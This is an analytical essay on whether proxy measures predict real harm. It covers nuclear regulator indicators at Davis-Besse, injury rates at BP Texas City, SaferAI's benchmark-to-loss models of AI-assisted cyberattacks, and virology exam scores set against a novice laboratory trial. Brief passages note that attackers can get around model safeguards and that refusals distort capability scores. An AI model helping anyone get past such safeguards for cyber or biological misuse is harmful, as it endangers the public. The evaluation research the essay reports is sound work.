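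The change in the leak rate was more informative than the indicator's colour, as were signs that weren't part of any indicator. Staff cleaned boric acid from the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, though the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. Acid clogged the radiation monitors' filters hundreds of times. Inspectors knew that the filters had also collected rust particles, but did not realise what this could mean. Because they considered the plant a good performer, it received fewer inspections, which made it harder to discover that its rating was wrong.

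GAO also found that neither the indicators nor the inspections directly measured safety culture, meaning how much priority an organisation gives to safety. FirstEnergy had put off changes that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of their cost, and had let its restart schedule limit how much acid workers removed. GAO recommended that the NRC look for early signs of declining safety culture. An NRC spokesman told CBS News that assessing safety culture was "too subjective to have any real effect on safety performance".

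The NRC did suspect cracked tubes before anyone found the hole. In 2001, after the discovery of large cracks at a plant in South Carolina, it asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a planned shutdown in March 2002. The NRC estimated the risk of waiting by multiplying two numbers:

0.02 broken tubes a year × 0.0027 chance of core damage after a break = 0.000054, or about 1 in 18,500 a year

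The NRC had no specific guidance for ordering a shutdown, so its staff used Regulatory Guide 1.174. The increase in the chance of core damage was more than five times the level above which the NRC does not normally consider a change. In September the staff had also concluded that the plant failed four of the guide's five principles. The NRC drafted a shutdown order but then let the plant run until mid-February. It later estimated the added chance of core damage during those seven weeks at about 1 in 200,000. This figure sounds much smaller because it covers a much shorter time.

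### Near misses as a check on the models

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme reviews past near misses. A precursor is an event such as a loss of outside power, or a period when important equipment was broken or unavailable. Analysts enter what happened into the plant's risk model, for example by setting a failed pump's probability of failure to 1. They then recalculate the chance of core damage and subtract the normal risk for the same period. If the result is 1 in 1,000 or more, the NRC calls the event a significant precursor.

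For Davis-Besse, the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) gave 6 in 1,000 over the year before the discovery. It covered two further problems that had come to light during the long shutdown. After a large leak, pumps would have had to collect water from the bottom of the reactor building and send it back through the core. Loose paint and insulation could have blocked the intake, and debris in the water would have ruined the high-pressure pumps. Three numbers produce most of the result:

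0.03 chance of a large break × 0.2 chance of a blocked intake × 0.8 chance that the pumps then fail to cope = 0.0048

The NRC's total was more than 100 times its 2001 estimate, mostly because the 2001 calculation had left out the hole in the lid and the blocked intake. That calculation had been fairly accurate about the danger it covered, and the NRC later revised the chance of a broken tube only from 2% to about 1% a year. More precise data on cracked tubes would not have corrected those omissions.

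Engineers can also learn from a single near miss, without waiting for a meltdown, that a model's ordinary inputs are too low. The NRC's standard model for Davis-Besse put the chance of a large break at 5 in a million a year, so the damaged lid had raised it 6,000-fold. Suppose one reactor in a fleet of 100 has a year like that every two decades. Averaged over 2,000 reactor-years, this alone would add 15 in a million to the yearly chance of a large break, three times the model's ordinary figure. It would add only about 3 in a million to average core damage frequency, far below the NRC's 1 in 10,000.

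The check is not fully independent, because analysts need a model to estimate how close an event came to an accident. For Davis-Besse, they used expert elicitation, a structured way of getting probability estimates from specialists, to judge how fast the hole had grown. When they varied the assumed chance of a blocked intake, the estimated risk ranged from around 5 in 1,000 to several in 100.

Precursor counts now also influence how much the NRC inspects. King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, reports in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that the yearly number of precursors has fallen by about 60% since 2000 and that scrams have roughly halved since the first years of the programme. White, yellow and red findings were about 70% less frequent after 2015 than before. King used these trends to support proposals that, with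 changes already approved, would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. The commissioners voted for the reduced inspection programme on March 25, 2026, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

The fall in scrams is good evidence of smoother operation, since emergency shutdowns are hard to overlook. The fall in inspection findings is weaker evidence. King attributes part of it to revised thresholds for security findings, and much of the rest to modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous. In future, a decline could also mean that inspectors are checking less. The commissioners have told the NRC's staff to assess the combined effect of the changes by December 2028.

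### Core melts predicted and observed

The accident record can rule out only very large errors in the calculated frequencies. The United States has had roughly 100 power reactors in operation and no core melt in the 47 years since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The chance of this would be about 63% if the true frequency were 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and about 95% if it were 1 in 100,000, so the record cannot be used to distinguish these frequencies. It is evidence against a frequency of 1 in 1,000, which would have given less than a 1% chance of no melts.

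The worldwide record looks worse. Counting only the best-known accidents, five power reactors had melted down by 2011: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Reactors worldwide had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years by then, so the rate was about one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, more than three times the NRC's figure of 1 in 10,000.

A defender of the calculations can reply that Chernobyl had a very different design from American reactors and that one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Counting Fukushima as one accident gives a rate of one per 5,000 reactor-years, and leaving out Chernobyl as well gives one per 7,500 over the same number of reactor-years. Operators also changed their plants after each accident, so the old rate may overstate today's risk. These corrections are reasonable, but they require deciding which accidents count after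 seeing them. The tsunami also supports the critics, because a calculation that treats reactors one at a time can miss an event that disables several together.

### Injury rates at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a processing unit when a tall distillation tower filled with liquid. The pressure forced flammable liquid out of a vent stack, and it exploded. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* reports that the accident killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people, many of them in or near work trailers beside the stack.

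The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former Secretary of State James Baker, examined BP's five American refineries. Its central finding was that BP had significantly reduced personal injuries and mistakenly taken this to mean that its process safety was acceptable (quoted in Fox News, *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion*). Process safety means preventing leaks, excess pressure, corrosion and similar failures (EHS Today, *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership*, 2007). A US Department of Energy summary (2007) concludes that the injury data gave BP a false sense of confidence.

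Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls and cuts. Handrails and gloves can prevent many of these, but they do not stop a tower from overfilling. The injury rate measures personal safety well enough, but BP mistakenly used it as a proxy for the risk of an accident with different causes. Texas City shows that a dangerous plant can have a good injury record, though one refinery is not enough to establish how weak the relationship is across the industry.

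After the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board urged BP to adopt new indicators of safety performance. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard set for refineries, Recommended Practice 754, with four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover releases of hazardous material, with the more serious ones in Tier 1. Tier 3 counts challenges to safety systems, such as a pressure-relief device having to open. Tier 4 tracks whether the company keeps up its protections, for example by doing inspections on time. Tiers 1 and 2 are lagging indicators, which record harm or loss of control after it happens, while Tiers 3 and 4 are meant as leading indicators, which should give warning beforehand.

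The lower tiers contain many more events, but a rise in them is a warning only if those events share causes with explosions. The NRC has checked its own indicators statistically by comparing them with its earlier ratings of 17 reactors. The indicators could generally separate the best reactors from the worst but were poor at identifying average ones, a group that included Davis-Besse. Unplanned changes in power and failures of safety systems matched the earlier ratings most closely. Those ratings were the regulator's own opinions, which were wrong about Davis-Besse.

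The NRC later tested one indicator, scrams with complications, against near misses from 2003 to mid-2006. The indicator flagged every near miss that involved a scram and had enough data. This is encouraging, but the test left out near misses without a scram, and the damaged lid at Davis-Besse was a near miss of that kind. The NRC expects a few serious events to occur with little or no warning from its indicators.

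### Causes, failure data and compulsory reports

The number of scrams is a more useful proxy than BP's injury rate because engineers know how a scram can lead to core damage. After a scram, other equipment has to work, and a fault tree gives the chance that it fails. An injury rate is not a comparable input to a model of how a tower overfills. The NRC expects an operator proposing a change to trace its effect on the risk model in the same way. It has set no yellow or red thresholds for some indicators whose effect nobody can trace.

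Analysts can use failure data to estimate the probability of each step on the path to an accident, because next year's pumps will mostly resemble this year's and counting failures doesn't affect how pumps behave. Analysts who multiply step probabilities in the same way for AI-assisted cyberattacks have to estimate what human attackers will do, and past data are a weaker guide to this because attackers adapt.

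The data also depend on compulsory reporting. American nuclear operators must give the NRC complete and accurate information and can face fines if they don't. The precursor analysis for Davis-Besse drew on three such reports, about the lid, the blocked intake and the pumps. FirstEnergy filed them only after the plant had shut down, and the NRC says the company had earlier given it inaccurate and incomplete information about the reactor. GAO accepted that operators have a duty to report truthfully but warned the NRC not to rely too heavily on that duty.

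## Cyberattack tests: from benchmark result to expected loss

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, has tried to calculate the cost of AI-assisted cyberattacks much as engineers calculate the risk of a reactor accident. Its researchers split an attack into steps, put a number on each and multiply the numbers. Nobody has records of how AI changes a criminal's chances, so they tell cybersecurity experts what an AI model can solve on a benchmark and ask what a criminal could do with that model. This explicitly links a test result to a loss in dollars per year.

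### Expected loss from an invented attack

Suppose ten criminal groups each attack five large companies a year. To succeed, a group has to enter the company's network, get malware (harmful software) working there, and then steal or extort something of value. The chances of success at these steps are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.4, each assuming the previous step succeeded. A successful attack costs the victim $10 million.

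10 groups × 5 attacks × 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.4 × $10 million = $10 million a year

Each attack has a 2% chance of success, so fifty attacks a year produce one success on average. The chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Then a new AI model comes out that is much better at writing malware, which doubles the second probability to 0.5 and the expected loss to $20 million. Defenders start using the same model to find weak points in their own networks, which halves the third probability to 0.2 and brings the expected loss back to $10 million. The model's malware score hasn't changed, so anyone judging the risk by that score would think the risk had doubled.

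### The pilot study

In their 2025 pilot, Murray and colleagues used a scenario with the same structure. A cybercrime group sends carefully targeted fraudulent emails to staff at one of America's 500 largest listed companies, gets in, installs malware and goes on to steal data or money or to demand a ransom. The scenario has six components:

1. the number of groups that would try this
2. the number of attempts each makes in a year
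3. the chance that the emails get them in
4. the chance that they develop and install working malware
5. the chance that they then achieve their aims
6. the damage per successful attack

The pilot covered only the fourth. The researchers chose it because writing malware depends on coding skill, for which benchmarks exist. They told the experts to assume that the criminals had full use of the AI model, so the estimates exclude any effect of safeguards.

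Their benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Cybench measures each puzzle's difficulty by the time the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers picked five puzzles, with times of 7, 42, 123, 244 and 330 minutes. For each one, they asked the experts to imagine an AI model that could reliably solve that puzzle but nothing harder, and to estimate the criminals' chance of success at the malware step with that model's help. The experts knew that professional forecasters had put the chance without AI at 25%.

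The estimates came from a four-stage procedure called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts spent seven and a half minutes reading about a puzzle and writing down a private estimate. They then saw one another's numbers, discussed them for five minutes and had two and a half minutes to revise. The researchers averaged the final answers without pressing anyone to agree. After discussing the easiest puzzle, one expert went from 75% to 30%.

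The researchers invited 20 experts. Seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two of these for misunderstanding what they had to estimate. According to the published summary, the chance of success is 25% without AI, 30–35% with the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% with a model that solves the whole benchmark.

The experts worked in two separate groups, which reached quite different conclusions. The table shows the average of each group's final answers. Two people answered only the first two questions.

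| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 72% | 38% |

For the hardest puzzle, the three remaining experts in Group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in Group B both answered 38%. The published range of 40–65% is a compromise between the two groups, and none of the five experts gave a figure inside it. In the invented example, Group B's figure would raise the expected loss from $10 million to about $15 million, and Group A's to about $29 million.

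Group A reasoned that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware work is messier than a puzzle, because it involves solving many connected problems at once, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of an AI model. Either view could be right, and the agreement within each group is weak evidence for its view because the members had just spent two hours persuading one another.

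The format may also have raised the estimates. The experts saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, and some said afterwards that they had felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. But two of the three remaining experts in Group A gave the 123-minute puzzle a lower estimate than the 42-minute one. One of them thought it demanded patience more than creativity, and so did not see its long solving time as a sign of greater danger. Experts also wanted to know how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once, any of which could change the estimate.

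Murray and colleagues concluded that building more hacking puzzles would not resolve the disagreement. They recommended tests that resemble the step in question more closely, such as uplift studies.

### From one step to a whole attack

In December 2025, SaferAI published a methodology that extends the pilot to every component of a scenario. Murray and colleagues first use crime statistics and past cases to estimate what the attacks cost without AI. They then pick an indicator for each number in the scenario, usually the benchmark whose tasks most resemble that part of the attack. The benchmark must still have tasks that the best models fail.

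Experts estimate each uncertain number at about five levels of model ability. They answer the same question as in the pilot, but a model now counts as able to solve a task only if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. For each estimate, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. A scenario with ten uncertain numbers requires about 50 sets of answers from each expert, which can take up to a month of part-time work.

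A computer then combines the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation. It picks an expert at random, draws one value from each of that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each repetition uses only one expert's ranges because someone who expects AI to help with one step may expect it to help with others too.

Multiplying uncertain estimates gives a result with a wider range. Suppose a calculation multiplies five numbers, each with a 90% chance of being between half and double its best guess. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product runs from about a fifth to about five times the best guess.

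The researchers ran one small check on the figures for attacks without AI. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities an expert was reviewing, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can spot a wrong number for ordinary attacks, which he has experience with, but it doesn't show whether he could do so for attacks that use an AI model nobody has built yet.

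### Nine scenarios and their ranges

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur invoice fraud to espionage by a major state. It uses Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, which tests whether a model can find real flaws in software.

They worked out one scenario in most detail. In it, ransomware groups of about ten people attack small and medium-sized businesses, copy their data, lock their computers and demand money. The calculation without AI is:

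10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The chance of success is the product of the attackers' chances of completing each of many steps, most of which are at least 50%. Recovery costs account for about $650,000 of the damage. The rest is the ransom, averaged over all victims, most of whom don't pay.

As a check, the researchers scaled up the ransom payments in this scenario to an assumed 3,000 similar criminals. They got about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024. This agreement lends some support to the starting point, but it depends on a rough guess at the number of criminals and isn't evidence about the effect of AI.

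The next table shows the estimated yearly loss in this scenario when the attackers use AI.

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves the hardest tasks selected from both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. The most likely loss nearly doubles from the first row to the second, but the two ranges overlap almost entirely. Better AI could still make a difference despite this overlap, because some of the uncertainty is common to both rows. For instance, nobody knows how many ransomware groups there are. This widens both ranges but largely cancels out when one row is divided by the other, so the model may estimate the change in risk better than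 the level of risk.

For the figures in the table and for the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then looked through its answers for implausible ones. Nine human experts, out of 43 whom the researchers approached, also estimated the effect of AI in this scenario, but the table does not show their estimates.

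The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger increase in total loss, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the humans were right, the table understates the danger, and the results for the other eight scenarios may too.

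In seven of the nine scenarios, the calculated loss was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder the skilled attackers in these two scenarios, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the calculation without AI used, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore comes from how they expressed uncertainty.

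The human experts disagreed most about quantities, and their disagreement grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task. One argued that AI can't remove the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation, which is being accepted by an established gang. Others doubted that gangs would want to attack much more often, because that would attract the police. A coding benchmark is little help in answering these questions about how criminals behave. Murray and colleagues use Cybench to estimate the size of a ransom, but they concede that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

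### Attackers' access and defenders' tools

The nine scenarios assume that criminals can use all of the AI model's capabilities. The researchers left out safeguards because determined attackers could get around them. A developer could therefore improve its safeguard scores considerably without changing the calculated loss. The researchers say that adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access could fix this.

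The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI, because the researchers think attackers are likely to adopt it faster. Events in 2026 make that omission harder to justify. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for cyber tasks at that point, and limited access to a few major technology companies under Project Glasswing, as IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes. Mozilla reported that the model had found 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser. Those findings contributed to 423 security fixes in April, more than in the previous 14 months combined.

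These figures come from *Cyber Superstorms*, a newsletter article that warns against reading too much into such counts, because criminals leave many flaws unexploited. The warning also applies to the benefits for defenders, since fixing 271 flaws reduces losses only if somebody would otherwise have exploited some of them. The third probability in the invented example may have fallen for companies with early access but hardly changed for a small business that installs updates late.

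### When the hard tasks run out

To use the mapping, the researchers need to place a real model at one of the levels the experts considered. This assumes that a model which solves a hard task also solves the easier ones. The assumption fits BountyBench badly. The best result available to the researchers came from an OpenAI agent that had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113, so they treated the agent as if it had solved the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. It had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder tasks.

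Scores also distinguish models less well as they approach the maximum. On Cybench, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in 2024. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran. Cybench probably leaves little room for 2026 models to score higher. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two models therefore looked similar, although the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. This violates Prentice's fourth condition, because the same score corresponded to different degrees of danger.

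Once a model solves the hardest task on the list, SaferAI's mapping gives the same loss for that model and every better one. The researchers then need a harder benchmark and a new round of expert estimates, which takes weeks or months. Models may have improved again by the time the experts finish.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on more realistic attacks. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which an AI agent has to carry out a whole attack step by step. Success there answers part of Group B's objection, since the agent has to solve connected problems rather than a single puzzle. But these tests also have little room left to measure improvement. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of the institute's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

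The institute also estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. A later estimate, which did not include Mythos Preview, put the doubling time at 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, but they solved so much of the test suite that their results are very uncertain. The Decoder notes that the increase could be a new trend or a single jump.

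A harder range would solve the ceiling problem for a while, but it would still provide only the step probabilities in SaferAI's calculation.

### Predictions and the losses of 2026

Murray and colleagues point out that real losses can prove a numerical forecast wrong. If a risk model predicts that yearly damage will be ten times higher than before AI, and it hardly changes, the model is probably wrong somewhere. A forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

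The ransomware scenario can't yet be checked in this way against losses in 2026, because the year isn't over and general crime statistics don't separate ten-person gangs that attack small businesses from other attackers. Many victims keep quiet, failed attacks leave few public traces, and it is often unclear whether the attackers used AI. Ransoms also vary a lot for other reasons. Surveys by the security company Sophos, which the researchers used for their estimates, found that average payments rose 2.6-fold in one year and fell by half in another. A near-doubling, like the one between the two rows of the table, could easily go unnoticed among swings of that size.

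The wide ranges make the forecasts even harder to check. A yearly loss of either $20 million or $1 billion would fit the forecast for the AI of October 2025. Data might reveal a tenfold error in the forecast of how much losses change, if somebody counted the same kind of attack in the same way each year, but could hardly refute the forecast of the yearly loss itself.

Even a good match would be only weak evidence about catastrophes. The researchers acknowledge that their method probably underestimates very large losses, because they ask experts about averages, not extreme cases. Also, no single attack on a small firm would come near SB 53's billion-dollar threshold.

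In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study a kind of attack that could cross that threshold. A worm is malware that spreads from one computer to another by itself. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters about a world in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite attack tools. If that ability were widely available, the median estimated chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 would roughly triple. Median expected damage from worms would rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

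This survey starts from an ability rather than a test score, so the experts did not have to guess what a puzzle result implies about real attacks. Someone still has to test whether a given AI model provides that ability, and Halstead and Righetti argue that AI companies should do so. One year of data can't confirm their estimate either, whether or not such an attack happens.

Some disasters have no close precedent. GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a list of reports from an AI governance research organisation, describes a catastrophic attack on the American power grid as a blackout that affects about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is some 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Past cases can suggest which steps such an attack would need, but they offer little help in estimating the chance that all those steps succeed.

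### The case for uncertain numbers

The modellers reply that people who act on test scores already rely on a mapping from score to harm, even if nobody has written it down. Murray and colleagues hope specific numbers will let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, recommends in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers state the key assumptions in their descriptions of cyber threats, including the tools, skills and resources an attack requires.

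The pilot supports this reply. Before it, two experts could disagree about the danger implied by the same Cybench score without knowing why. The pilot showed that much of the disagreement was about whether skill at isolated puzzles carries over to a messy attack, which an uplift study could test.

In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one commenter guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than modelling the steps, especially if the experts knew more about the AI model than its benchmark scores. The modellers agreed that using only two benchmarks was probably their main limitation. They said they were adding records of real incidents and more realistic tests, including simulated networks.

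Murray and colleagues acknowledge that, although small steps are easier to estimate than a whole attack, a list of steps will miss some methods of attack. Experts may also each imagine a different method when they judge the same step, so multiplying their estimates can give a probability for an attack that none of them had in mind. An expert who estimates the overall chance of success avoids that problem, but it is harder for others to see what the estimate depends on.

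Researchers could compare the two approaches on crimes common enough to be counted. One panel would forecast next year's losses directly and another would estimate them step by step, both with the same information about the AI models available to criminals. If the direct forecasts were more accurate, the step-by-step estimates would still help in deciding what to test or defend first, but they would be a poor basis for claiming that a particular score means a particular loss.

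## Virology tests: exam scores, forecasts and a laboratory trial

Researchers asked specialists to estimate directly how likely a deadly epidemic would be if AI models reached a certain score on a virology exam, without estimating each step of an attack. Another team then ran a laboratory trial to find out whether untrained people could do more of the practical work with AI than without it. The trial tests one reason the exam scores are alarming, the assumption that a model with an expert's score can give a novice an expert's skills. It can't show whether the specialists were right about epidemics.

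### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong and how to fix them. SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published it in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety. A few virologists had to agree on the solution to each problem, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The test-taker sees a list of statements, usually four to ten, and must pick out all the true ones. Someone guessing at random would get at most about one question in 16 right.

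About three dozen virologists answered questions in their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet, but not AI or colleagues. Their average score was 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. The first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out in February 2024.

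By spring 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of leading virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio has since evaluated an unreleased model that scored higher than any it had tested before.

The test required virologists to judge a whole list of statements correctly. In a laboratory they don't have to do that, and they can look at the sample, repeat the experiment and ask a colleague. Their average of 22% therefore doesn't mean that they usually fail at their jobs.

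Refusals can also distort the models' scores. On two related biology tests, SecureBio found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused to answer between 35% and 90% of the questions. If testers count refusals as wrong answers, the score understates what a model with strong safeguards can do for anyone who gets past them. SecureBio therefore corrects for refusals when it compares models on those tests.

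### Experts' forecasts of an epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked them for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that probability would change in each of 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability.

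The experts' median forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. Several other assumed abilities raised it by similar amounts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the generalists' results as similar.

Both groups were badly wrong about timing. Most participants thought no model would match the virologists on the VCT until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

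The experts' median forecast was 1.25% for a scenario in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders.

The experts' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic was slightly higher if a model did well on an exam (1.5%) than if half of non-experts could actually make influenza (1.25%). This is odd, because the exam matters as something that might indicate that skill, so the skill itself should be at least as alarming. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since the medians are imprecise and a model that troubleshoots experiments could also help trained biologists. But they suggest that the experts assumed a very strong link between exam scores and practical ability.

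A conditional forecast also differs from an estimate of what a score causes. The survey asked about models passing the test by early 2026, which most participants expected to happen much later. Someone imagining that world might reasonably suppose that AI had advanced faster in every other way, and raise the forecast for that reason. The fivefold increase would then partly reflect general surprise at AI progress.

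### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) tested the link between exam scores and practical ability. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Most of the researchers work at Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or were brief.

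The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave all of them four hours of training in how to use AI. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the safety filters that would normally block some answers. Participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

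The participants had five tasks, which together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic code. The virus was harmless. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with the internet alone did so (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who also had AI (5.2%).

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but it was slightly larger and met that standard among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

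### What four completions against five can rule out

AI's effect on the completion rate is very uncertain because there were few completions. The rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having cut the completion rate by about three quarters or having multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than they expected. With a base rate of 6.6%, they calculated that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a completion rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (about 17%). So even if AI nearly doubled the number of people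 who completed the core tasks, the researchers would probably have found no significant difference.

The result is strong evidence against a very large effect. If the models had made novices five times as likely to succeed, about 25 people in the AI group should have completed the core tasks, but only four did. The result is also strong evidence against the 40.4% completion rate the researchers had planned for, but not against the ratio between their two planned rates, about 2.1, which lies inside the confidence interval.

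To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that it helps at all. For completing the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, which usually calls for caution, but several alternative models gave broadly similar combined estimates.

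By the usual formula, a trial that measured only completed sequences would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.42-fold increase from a base rate of 6.6%. That is nearly 20 times as many as took part.

An easier alternative is to count partial progress, much as the NRC learns from near misses at reactors. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But the steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. If a few more people in the AI group started well, that group would be ahead at most of the following steps too. The AI group did not have a higher rate on the last step of one core task, so an early lead did not always last to the end.

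### From the exam to the bench

Novices lose some of the benefit of AI even on problems that need no laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who worked without AI on three of the four tests that had expert results. But the models often did better alone than novices did using them.

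On the VCT, novices with AI scored 28%. They could use o3, which had scored 43.8% by itself, so their score was more than a third lower than the model's. The comparison is rough, because only ten people, none with a science background, took the written tests.

Still, 28% is higher than the virologists' 22.1%. If the VCT met Prentice's fourth condition as a proxy for laboratory skill, novices with AI would be at least as good at laboratory work as those virologists. No virologists took part in the Active Site trial, but it is hard to believe that only one in 20 would have finished it. The same VCT score apparently indicates more laboratory skill in someone with years of practice than in a novice using AI.

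Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write exam questions in technical language and include the relevant facts, whereas a novice has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them to the model. The novice may then not recognise a bad answer. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

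The participants' behaviour partly supports this explanation. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model, though images might have helped it identify the problem. But people who used AI more or uploaded more images did no better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have changed much. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. By the eighth week, the AI group had become less convinced that AI helped them, while the group without it had become more convinced that it would have.

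YouTube's popularity fits a common argument about tacit knowledge, which is hard-to-describe know-how that people acquire by watching and practising. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, better exam scores will mean little added risk, because even a model's perfect written advice can't teach a beginner manual skill.

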